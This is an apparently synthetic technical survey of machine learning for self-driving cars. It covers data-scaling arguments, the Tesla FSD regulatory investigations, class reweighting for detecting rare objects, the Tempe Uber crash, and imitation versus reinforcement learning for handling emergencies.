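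There is also some reason to hope that the exponents can improve. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that training a policy to predict how its surroundings will change makes additional data more valuable. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which converts ordinary video into training scenes for driving, reports better closed-loop results on long-tail events, but finds that the benefit depends on how well the source videos match those events. None of these studies plots serious crashes in rare situations against the amount of training data, which would be needed to settle the question.

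### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

In the 2018 talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Carnegie Mellon safety engineer Koopman explains why driving until something goes wrong, fixing it, and carrying on could fail even if every repair were perfect. A developer might favor this approach and consider the curves irrelevant.

Suppose two cars each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One car's surprises come in 100 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles, while the other's come in 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix each type the first time it appears. If the types occur independently, the share still undiscovered after M miles is exp(−M/m), where m is the average number of miles between occurrences of one type.

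| Miles driven | Miles between surprises, 100 types | Miles between surprises, 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million |
| 100 billion | Practically no surprises left | 2.7 million |

Koopman's example ends at a billion miles. By then, the first car is extremely safe, but the second has improved by only 1 per cent, even though its engineers have fixed about 1,000 problems.

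The argument is valid, but it depends on a distribution that nobody has published. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the next slide. A developer could learn something about the distribution by counting how often the same kinds of failure recur. If nearly every new failure is of a kind the engineers haven't seen, most of the risk is still undiscovered. If the same kinds keep recurring, the tail is shorter and the engineers have a list to work through. The count depends on which failures they treat as the same kind.

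The example also assumes that surprises are unrelated. Suppose instead that each repair also fixed 99 similar problems. The second car would then have 1,000 groups of surprises rather than 100,000 types, and after a billion miles it would go 2.7 million miles between surprises rather than 1.01 million. This is why it matters so much whether networks generalise in the way Zheng and colleagues found.

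A larger fleet also helps, provided that the cars detect and record their own failures. A million cars that each cover 10,000 miles a year would drive 100 billion miles in a decade. That distance is feasible for a large carmaker but not for a test fleet.

Mobileye executives Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) work through a milder scenario in *Autonomous decisions*. They imagine 1,000 dangerous situations, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour of driving, so that a car fails once every million hours. Engineers must eliminate 900 of these situations to reach one failure every 10 million hours. A million cars each driving an hour a day would meet one such situation a day, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that eliminating the 900 would take around three years.

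It would actually take more than six years, because the remaining cases turn up less often as the engineers fix others. The last hundred of the 900 take far longer to find than the first hundred. This strengthens their point, though six years is hardly hopeless. They acknowledge that no one knows how the tail is structured and that the truth could be better or worse than their example.

In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that retraining on a known failure sometimes doesn't fix it, contrary to the assumption in the table above. Koopman also says that developers need to catch only enough edge cases to leave an acceptable risk, not all of them, and thinks that reaching that point is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

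### Would it take 10⁴⁰ times more data?

The most dramatic number in this debate comes from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take a scaling exponent of 0.1 and ask what it would cost to lower the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶. The required increase in data is the improvement raised to the power 1/α, so a 10,000-fold improvement needs

(10⁴)^(1/0.1) = 10⁴⁰

times as much data, along with a similar increase in the size of the network. No fleet could supply that.

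The exponent of 0.1 comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's account of research on language models, and the measured exponents for driving are larger. With the Li Auto figure of 0.19, the same calculation gives about 10²¹. With NVIDIA's 0.40, it gives about 10¹⁰ if one ignores the floor. Changing the exponent from 0.1 to 0.4 changes the answer by 30 orders of magnitude, which is a good reason not to rely on any of these numbers. Mobileye's theoretical argument about signal and noise doesn't determine the exponent either, because it yields 0.1 if the tail has one particular steepness and 0.25 if it is steeper, and the steepness for driving is unknown.

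A deeper problem with the calculation is that the studies measured how far a predicted path was from a human's, or how well a network predicted the next movement, and neither is a probability of crashing. No useful policy will ever match every human choice to within a millionth.

Suppose, for illustration, that a car's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, and that the car hits something when the error exceeds two metres. Cutting the standard deviation to 40 centimetres would reduce collisions by a factor of about 110. With an exponent of 0.19, that would take only about three times as much data.

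The example shows only that one can't convert a scaling exponent into a crash rate without knowing how the largest errors behave. Real driving errors probably don't follow such a simple curve. Failing to recognise a fallen motorcyclist is a different kind of error from drifting slightly off course, and better lane-keeping won't prevent it. Mobileye's 10⁴⁰ is therefore not a forecast for driving, but the driving studies don't show that more of the same data would be enough either.

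### Tesla as a partial test

Tesla can draw on the largest customer fleet of any developer. Even so, the US regulator has been investigating several serious weaknesses in Tesla's supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in conditions that the fleet encounters every day. This suggests that the amount of data is not the main obstacle.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. By the end of that stage, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. On 18 March 2026, it opened the next stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002) that will assess whether FSD can detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

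NHTSA was still collecting evidence on 2 July, the date of its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). An AI-generated Chinese news article by 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, described the investigation as still unresolved on 5 December.

On 9 October 2025, NHTSA announced a separate investigation into traffic violations, covering 2.88 million cars, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The regulator was reviewing 58 reports of violations such as running red lights and entering the wrong side of the road, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases the car had entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. NHTSA also said it would examine how FSD behaves near rail crossings, after US senators complained of a growing number of near-collisions there. Electrek counted three FSD investigations running at once when the low-visibility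 case moved to its second stage in March 2026.

Red lights and low sun are common, and a fleet of millions of cars must encounter both constantly. Missing data is therefore unlikely to explain these failures, except perhaps at unusual junctions or signals. This is evidence against the idea that a large enough fleet will solve every problem, but it is weaker evidence about the long tail because these conditions are not rare.

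Tesla's cars drive by camera alone, which complicates the comparison. The crashes in EA26002 involved glare, fog or airborne dust. If the camera picks up almost nothing, more clips of fog will not supply the missing detail, though they could teach the system to slow down or alert the driver sooner. NHTSA has asked for material connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. The document may show what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras.

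Human supervision also distorts the record, because attentive drivers prevent many crashes that the software would have caused, while inattentive drivers fail to prevent some. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these investigations, or tell whether nine crashes is many or few, without knowing how many miles FSD drove in the relevant conditions.

The cases also differ in how incidents were reported. The red-light investigation draws partly on owners' complaints, which publicity can increase. For the low-visibility investigation, NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints. Seven of that investigation's nine crashes were reported by the press or in filings that companies must make to the regulator. Electrek says that NHTSA suspects Tesla of under-reporting such crashes, so the true number could be higher.

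There is little evidence that newer versions perform better. Tesla began developing an update for poor visibility in June 2024, but by March 2026 it had not told NHTSA whether it had installed the update or in which cars, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Feds intensify investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software*. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reported that the update might have prevented three of the nine crashes. Version 15, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather, but 试驾备忘录 cites only one owner's experience in fog and Elon Musk's approval as evidence of its performance.

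In July 2026, NHTSA closed an older investigation of 695,000 Teslas for unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed it because the demonstrated hazard to drivers and others was low. That is reassuring about the severity of the problem, but it doesn't establish that later software brakes unexpectedly less often, or that additional fleet data was responsible for any improvement.

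## Does reweighting help perception learn rare objects?

Reweighting helps a perception system learn moderately rare objects but helps much less with the rarest ones. It makes some training examples count for more, either by scaling up their loss or by sampling them more often, so a developer can try it without collecting more driving data. Recent detectors have improved on the rarest classes mainly by making better use of cameras and of images from outside the driving data.

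### How uneven the data are

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the most widely used public driving datasets, with 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. Annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each object in 23 classes, twice per second of driving. The data card *NuScenes Dataset* lists the totals, and *nuScenes by Motional*, from Scale AI, which labelled the data, gives the same figures for cars and adults.

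| Class | Labelled boxes | Car boxes for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 1 |
| Adult | 208,240 | 2.4 |
| Debris | 3,016 | 164 |
| Child | 2,066 | 239 |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 460 |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 981 |
| Ambulance | 49 | 10,068 |

The box counts overstate how much a network can learn about the rare classes. An object that stays in view for a whole scene gets about 40 boxes, so the 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 wheelchairs, and the 49 ambulance boxes from two ambulances. The imbalance between classes is probably greater on ordinary streets, because Caesar and colleagues picked the scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, partly to include rare classes.

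The standard nuScenes test hides poor detection of rare objects. It scores only ten classes, leaves out strollers and debris, and groups children, construction workers and police officers with adults as pedestrians. A detector could miss every child and still miss only about 1 per cent of pedestrians.

### Why detectors get rare classes wrong

*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) appears to be the first study of 3D detection to cover rare classes as well as common ones. It scores each class by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms. CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, scored 81.2 on adults, 0.1 on children and 0.1 on strollers.

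Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose the sensors return a reading x that could be a child or a short adult. The odds are

P(child | x) / P(adult | x) = [P(x | child) / P(x | adult)] × [n_child / n_adult]

where n is the number of examples of each class. In nuScenes the last factor is about 1/100, so the reading has to fit a child 100 times better than an adult before "child" becomes the likelier label. Ordinary training teaches a network to answer this way, and that is correct if all mistakes cost the same. It goes wrong when they don't, for instance if the planner would have left extra room for a child.

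The mistakes Peri and colleagues found fit this account. Their detector most often mistook rare classes for the most common class in the same group, such as emergency vehicles for cars and children for adults. Some of this confusion may be spurious, because they counted any detection within two metres of an object as a match, and adults often walk beside children and strollers. They also devised a version of AP meant to give partial credit for calling a child an adult, but their definition applies this leniency to the opposite mistake, calling an adult a child.

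Rare objects are also hard to detect for reasons other than scarcity. Strollers and children are small and reflect few laser pulses, and Peri and colleagues say that lidar data are too sparse even for people to recognise some of these objects. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) adds that camera-only detectors struggle because some classes look alike and objects within one class vary greatly.

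### The standard remedies

Resampling draws rare examples more often. If there are C classes and class c has n_c examples, drawing each of its examples with probability

1 / (C × n_c)

makes every class equally common in training. Detection complicates this because the program draws whole frames, and an average labelled nuScenes frame contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians. Repeating a frame with a wheelchair in it repeats the cars too. Developers therefore also cut rare objects out of some scenes and paste them into others. But these are still the same few objects, so the network may simply memorise them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VERIA*, generate new synthetic objects instead and check them before use, which improved detection of rare classes on two datasets.

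Inverse-frequency weighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the loss on each example of class c by

w_c = N / (C × n_c)

where N is the total number of examples. With 500,000 cars and 500 examples of a rare class, which is close to the real figures for cars and wheelchairs, each rare example counts as much as 1,000 cars. So does each wrong label. If annotators mislabelled five of the 500 boxes, those five would carry the weight of 5,000 cars.

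Cui, Jia and colleagues proposed a gentler scheme in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019). They argue that new examples of a common class add less and less, because they resemble earlier ones. Suppose a class contains V distinguishable examples, each equally likely to come up. After n draws, the expected number of different ones is

E(n) = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), where β = 1 − 1/V

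and each example gets a weight proportional to 1/E(n). With β = 0.9999, V is 10,000. The 500,000 cars then count as 10,000 different examples and the 500 rare objects as 488, so the ratio of weights is about 20 to 1.

| Weighting | Weight of one rare example (car = 1) | Rare class's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| Class-balanced, β = 0.999 | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| Class-balanced, β = 0.9999 | 20.5 | 2% |
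| Class-balanced, β = 0.99999 | 199 | 17% |
| Inverse frequency | 1,000 | 50% |

The result depends heavily on β, which the developer has to choose by trial and error. One V also probably doesn't suit every class. The formula treats 500 wheelchair boxes as 488 different examples, even if they show only 13 wheelchairs.

Focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), goes by difficulty rather than class. If the network gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss is

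−(1 − p)^γ × log p

With γ = 2, focal loss divides the ordinary loss by 10,000 for a car that the network recognises with 99 per cent confidence, but keeps 81 per cent of it for a stroller recognised with only 10 per cent confidence. The network also tends to give a wrong label a low probability, so focal loss can concentrate training on the annotators' errors. Focal loss is not enough by itself. Peri and colleagues trained CenterPoint with focal loss and the usual data augmentation, which includes resampling, and it still scored 0.1 on children and strollers.

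Logit adjustment corrects for class frequency directly. A logit is a network's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, change it to

adjusted logit for c = logit for c − τ × log(n_c / N)

With τ = 1, this cancels the factor n_child / n_adult in the odds above. They also give a version that builds the correction into the training loss.

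Reweighting risks false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of the adults in nuScenes look more like children to the sensors, and 5 per cent of the children look more like adults. A fully corrected detector would find about 1,960 of the 2,066 children but also label about 10,400 adults as children, so only 16 per cent of its "child" labels would be right. Resampling and inverse-frequency weights also shift a detector towards the rare class. Mistaking adults for children might only make the car overcautious, but detecting debris that isn't there could make it brake hard in front of other traffic.

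### Do the weights keep working?

Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights can fade during long training. A plausible explanation is that once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, only by becoming more confident. In simple linear models, the boundary between two classes then moves towards the position with the widest margin on both sides, and the weights don't affect where that position is.

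Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weights' fading effect to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as confidence grows. When they used a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their effect. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proved that for linear classifiers trained this long, adding a constant to the logits isn't enough either, and the correction has to multiply them.

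It isn't clear how much this matters for detectors. Peri and colleagues trained theirs for only 20 passes through the data. A detector at that stage probably still makes mistakes on its training examples, so the weights should have some effect. The scores of 0.1 are more likely due to too few distinct examples and too few laser points.

### Results on long-tailed 3D detection

Peri and colleagues tested switching resampling off for the last five training passes so that the network finished on a realistic mixture of classes. For CenterPoint, this raised the average score on the rarest classes (those with fewer than 5,000 boxes) from 4.3 to 7.4, but lowered it on common classes from 77.1 to 73.8. Two other detectors got worse on both groups.

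Adding a camera helped more. When the researchers kept only those lidar detections that had a camera detection nearby, CenterPoint's score rose from 8.7 to 31.6 on strollers and from 0.1 to 5.3 on children. Later work has taken this much further. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, a paper since updated with detectors from 2025 and 2026, report these averages on nuScenes:

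| Detector | Common classes | Rarest classes |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CenterPoint with the camera filter of Peri and colleagues | 77.1 | 9.4 |
| CCF, a general-purpose detector from 2026 | 79.8 | 9.2 |
| FOMO-3D | 79.9 | 27.6 |
| Ma and colleagues | 80.7 | 29.2 |
| Ma and colleagues, given perfect camera boxes | 85.9 | 73.6 |

CCF uses both lidar and cameras, but it does no better on the rarest classes than the simple filter from 2022. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) made the big improvement by adding large vision models that had already learned about objects and distances from other images. Ma and colleagues combine a lidar detector with an ordinary image detector. When the two disagree about what an object is, their program takes the label from the camera and the position from the lidar.

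In their step-by-step results, the image detector raised the score on the rarest classes from 4.3 to 16.9, and training it on more labelled images raised that to 23.5. Adjusting the two detectors' confidence scores and combining them more carefully brought it to 29.2. This last step includes a correction for class frequency similar to logit adjustment, but most of the gain came from giving the system more information.

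The small lead over FOMO-3D may not mean much, because Ma and colleagues tuned their method on validation data and also report validation results. Their system also has a serious weakness at long range that the averages don't show. It scored 37.0 on children within 30 metres but only 1.5 on children further away. A car travelling at 45 mph covers 30 metres in a second and a half. The system's score for adults beyond 30 metres was 63.9, so it would often detect a distant child as some kind of pedestrian, but it would rarely identify that pedestrian as a child.

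### A thousand to one or a million to one

The standard remedies were designed for much milder imbalance than the million to one that Liu and Feng describe. With 500 million cars and 500 rare objects, inverse-frequency weighting would make one rare example, or one labelling error, count as much as a million cars. The class-balanced loss with β = 0.9999 would give the rare class too little weight. Each rare example would count 20.5 times as much as a car, the same as with only 500,000 cars, because adding cars beyond that number barely changes the weights. The rare class would therefore get only 0.002 per cent of the total weight.

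The million is a rough figure. Liu and Feng take it from a study of how many miles a company would have to drive to demonstrate safety. That study didn't count objects in training data, so it is better evidence of how rare dangerous events are than of how rare strollers are.

The ratio between the most and least common classes doesn't alone determine how well a detector does. That ratio is 2,500 to 1 in Argoverse 2, another public dataset, and 1,670 to 1 in the 18-class version of nuScenes that Peri and colleagues used. Yet their version of CenterPoint scored 30.2 on the rarest classes in Argoverse 2 and only 3.5 on those in nuScenes. The datasets also differ in their classes and sensors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio. Resampling may explain part of the higher Argoverse 2 score, since an earlier version of CenterPoint scored only 14.1 on the same classes. Peri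 and colleagues attribute their improvement to class-balanced sampling and better use of successive lidar scans, but they don't separate the two effects.

### The Tempe crash

Class weights alone could not have fixed the software in the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was an Uber test vehicle with a safety operator at the wheel. The victim was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US transport safety board's report on the crash, gives the software's changing interpretation of what was ahead:

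| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

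The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane.

A more accurate classifier might have helped, because when the software consistently labelled someone as a pedestrian, it could sometimes predict from their movement that they would cross. But Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, even though its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

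The car could have stopped in time if the system had kept the earlier positions, whatever label it assigned. By the NTSB's figures, the car was about 48 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. Within Uber's own limits on braking, it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres.

When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for another second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent braking in response to false alarms. A reweighted detector that raised more false alarms would have given engineers more reason to keep such a delay.

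The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause and attributed several contributing failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking, and braked without the delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. It both classified her correctly and predicted her path, so it's unclear from the simulation how much each change contributed.

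## Why do policies that copy human drivers handle emergencies badly?

Even when a car has identified everything around it correctly, a policy that only copies human drivers often chooses badly in an emergency, because its training data contain few emergencies and its objective doesn't distinguish dangerous mistakes from other mistakes. Its small errors can also lead the car into situations missing from that data. Refining the policy with rewards and penalties has reduced failures in simulation, but the result depends on how developers define those rewards and penalties and on what the simulator contains.

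For recorded moment i, let oᵢ be the observation, such as a set of camera images, and yᵢ the path or control command that the human driver chose. Behaviour cloning looks for a policy π that minimises the average error

(1/N) × [ℓ(y₁, π(o₁)) + ℓ(y₂, π(o₂)) + … + ℓ(y_N, π(o_N))]

where ℓ measures how far the policy's output is from the human's. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain that ℓ is usually a distance for policies that output a path directly, and a penalty on wrongly predicted tokens for those built on language models. Either way, the formula covers only the recorded moments and takes no account of what would happen next.

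### Few emergencies to copy

Good drivers avoid most emergencies by slowing down early, so recordings of them show the early braking and not the swerve that a later reaction would have required. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a Waymo policy on about 60 days of expert driving that included no real collisions. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), another Waymo study, points out that the few emergency manoeuvres in a dataset may also be poor examples.

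Emergencies can also call for abrupt changes of behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık et al., 2020) gives the example of a car turning left across traffic. If the oncoming car slows, the turn is safe, but if it speeds up slightly, the turning car has to stop. A network tends to respond similarly to similar situations, so it may choose something between turning and stopping, such as stopping halfway across the junction, which could be worse than either.

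To address this, they trained one policy to copy timid driving and another to copy aggressive driving, then used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to learn when to switch between them. In simulated near-accidents, this approach was safer and more efficient than imitation alone.

### Small errors and unfamiliar states

Covariate shift can get worse with every step. Once a policy has drifted 20 centimetres towards the kerb, its next action is less reliable and may take it further off course. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe how much these errors can accumulate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

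Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in states the expert visits, and let each step of driving cost between 0 and 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case, the policy then never gets back to familiar states and pays the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Adding this up over T possible starting points gives the bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

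cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 10. This upper limit isn't far-fetched. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes, which gives 4.7 for these values.

Their own method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing data. The expert drives first, and a policy trains on the recording. The policy then drives while the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action. These labelled states join the dataset, a new policy trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the best of these policies satisfies

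cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same error rate, the extra cost is 0.1 plus the constant, compared with 10 for plain cloning.

The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because its ε is the error rate in the states the policies themselves reach, which are probably harder. More importantly for emergencies, u is small only if the expert can recover from the mistake. If a car brakes so late that nobody could prevent a crash, u may be as large as T, and the bound goes back to 10. DAgger therefore protects against gradual drift much better than against a single irreversible error.

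It is also awkward to use on a real road, since an unfinished policy has to get into dangerous situations before anyone can label them. Ross and colleagues tested it on video games, including a racing game. Current versions work around this problem. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), an expert takes over before an accident, and the policy trains on the takeover and then practises in a reconstruction of the scene. *OPTED* (2026) replaces the human expert with a software teacher that learns without rendered camera images, which makes the teacher much more efficient to train.

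### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict a driver's actions accurately from something that doesn't cause them. Bansal and colleagues gave their network the car's recent motion as an input, and they warn that a network trained this way may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. Such a network does well on recordings, where the human has already begun to brake, but when it drives the car itself, nobody brakes first, so the car doesn't stop.

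A three-second emergency stop recorded ten times a second gives 30 frames of braking. In 29 of them, the car was already braking in the previous frame, so a policy that repeats the previous action predicts every frame correctly except the first, when the driver reacted to the danger.

The researchers fixed this by deleting the past motion from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other information. They then ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign, and the network responded correctly in all of them. But the fix addresses only one misleading input, and developers may not know which other misleading inputs a network relies on.

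### ChauffeurNet

Bansal and colleagues concluded that 30 million examples of expert driving were not enough for pure imitation. Their network's input was a top-down drawing of the road with a box for each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. It still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

ChauffeurNet changed the training in two main ways. It altered some recorded paths by moving the car up to half a metre along each axis and turning it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to where the human had gone. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. It also added penalties to the loss, including penalties for overlapping another road user and for leaving the road. The original data contained no collisions, so the altered paths provided examples for the collision penalty.

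The researchers added these changes in stages and tested each version in simulation, on 20 variations of each scenario:

| Version | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a bad position on a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Collided about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never |
| Altered paths added | Collided about half the time | In the slower half of cases |
| Penalties added as well | Collided about half the time | In the slower half of cases |
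| Same, with imitation at half weight | Collided about half the time | Always |
| Same, with imitation switched off for a random half of examples | Collided in 10% of cases | Always |

The collision penalty did little to fix the parked-car problem until the researchers turned imitation off for half of the examples. Halving the weight of imitation on every example was not enough, plausibly because the incentive to follow the human's path outweighed the penalty whenever imitation was on.

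These tests are small, so 10 per cent means only two collisions, and in the fastest variations there may have been no time to avoid the parked car. The last version also did worse than the half-weight one behind a slow vehicle, where it twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. It still drove a real car, although the researchers said it could not yet fully compete with conventional motion planners.

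The imitation-only version drove worse than the final version, but it predicted the human's path more accurately on 10,000 ordinary recorded examples. A developer who relied on that measure would have chosen the imitation-only version.

### Adding a reward to imitation

Four years later, Lu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss if a Waymo planner drove it, and the researchers used its scores to pick out the hardest 1, 10 and 50 per cent. Their objective was to maximise

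expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the human's actions

where λ sets the strength of imitation. The reward contains only two penalties. One starts when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle and reaches 1 at contact. The other starts a metre inside the edge of the road, reaches 1 at the edge and stops growing at 2, a metre beyond it. Everything else about good driving has to come from the human examples.

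The researchers compared the combined policy with three others, and all did best when trained on the hardest 10 per cent of segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and route progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
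| Imitation in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined policy had 38 per cent fewer failures on the hardest segments than the better of the two imitation methods, and 55 per cent fewer than plain cloning. But across all segments, it did no better than imitation in a simulator. It also covered about 9 per cent less ground, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. The reward helped where human examples were scarce, as the researchers had predicted.

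Plain cloning depended much more on the mixture of training data:

| Cloning trained on | Training segments | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 6.4 million | 9.74% | 4.35% |
| Hardest 10% | 400,000 | 5.79% | 3.64% |
| Hardest 1% | 40,000 | 7.66% | 6.85% |

Training on difficult segments helped at first, even with a sixteenth of the data. Training only on the hardest 1 per cent made cloning much worse at ordinary driving, and worse on the hardest segments than training on the hardest 10 per cent. Because that set was both the smallest and the hardest, the experiment can't show whether the cause was too little data or too little ordinary driving. The combined policy's failure rates were nearly the same whether it was trained on the full dataset or the hardest 1 per cent, but its route progress fell from 95 to 75 per cent with the smaller set.

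The study's main weakness is that the simulator replayed other road users exactly as recorded. If the policy braked earlier than the human had, the car behind didn't slow down and might drive into it. When the researchers examined 40 failures of the combined policy, 15 were collisions of this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for imitation in a simulator. Replay may therefore exaggerate the combined policy's failures. It also means the policy never practised with road users who respond to its actions, and in many emergencies the outcome depends on how both drivers react.

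### Self-play without human data

In self-play, copies of the same policy control every road user in the simulator, so they all react to one another. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a policy this way at Apple, without any human driving data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). It covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on one eight-GPU computer. The researchers randomly varied each simulated driver's rewards, so some drivers were cautious and others ran red lights or, occasionally, drove against the traffic. This produces dangerous encounters without anyone scripting them.

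The trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres between police-recorded crashes. The two figures are not comparable because the simulated drivers were all copies of one policy set to put safety first, and they received positions and speeds directly instead of estimating them from cameras.

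In a better test, the policy had 187 collisions across 44,097 scenarios based on real traffic. The researchers judged that it was at fault in only five, which were also the only ones it could have avoided. In most of the others, another vehicle swerved into the car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

Even in this simulator, ordinary driving came to dominate the data as the policy improved. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore estimated how much better or worse each action had turned out than expected, and discarded the samples with the smallest differences, up to 80 per cent of the total. These samples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, much as Liu and Feng's theorem assumes of ordinary clips. Unlike a fixed archive, the simulator can also generate more driving to replace them.

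However, self-play can produce driving conventions that people don't share. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to correct this by penalising differences from a policy that had copied a small amount of human driving. They tested the results on 10,000 scenarios with replayed human traffic.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
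|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with a human example | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning in a simulator | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human data is about 200 scenarios, which probably include no real emergencies. The data must therefore have helped mainly by teaching the policy what other drivers expect, such as waiting instead of squeezing through a gap. But the policy left the road more often than it did with self-play alone.

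Developers have started to apply these methods outside simplified simulators. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a camera-only planner to copy a policy that was trained by reinforcement learning rather than by copying people. PlusAI (2026), a self-driving truck company, uses self-play in its driving system, but a separate safety layer checks the proposed paths for collisions.

### Learning from a policy's own failures

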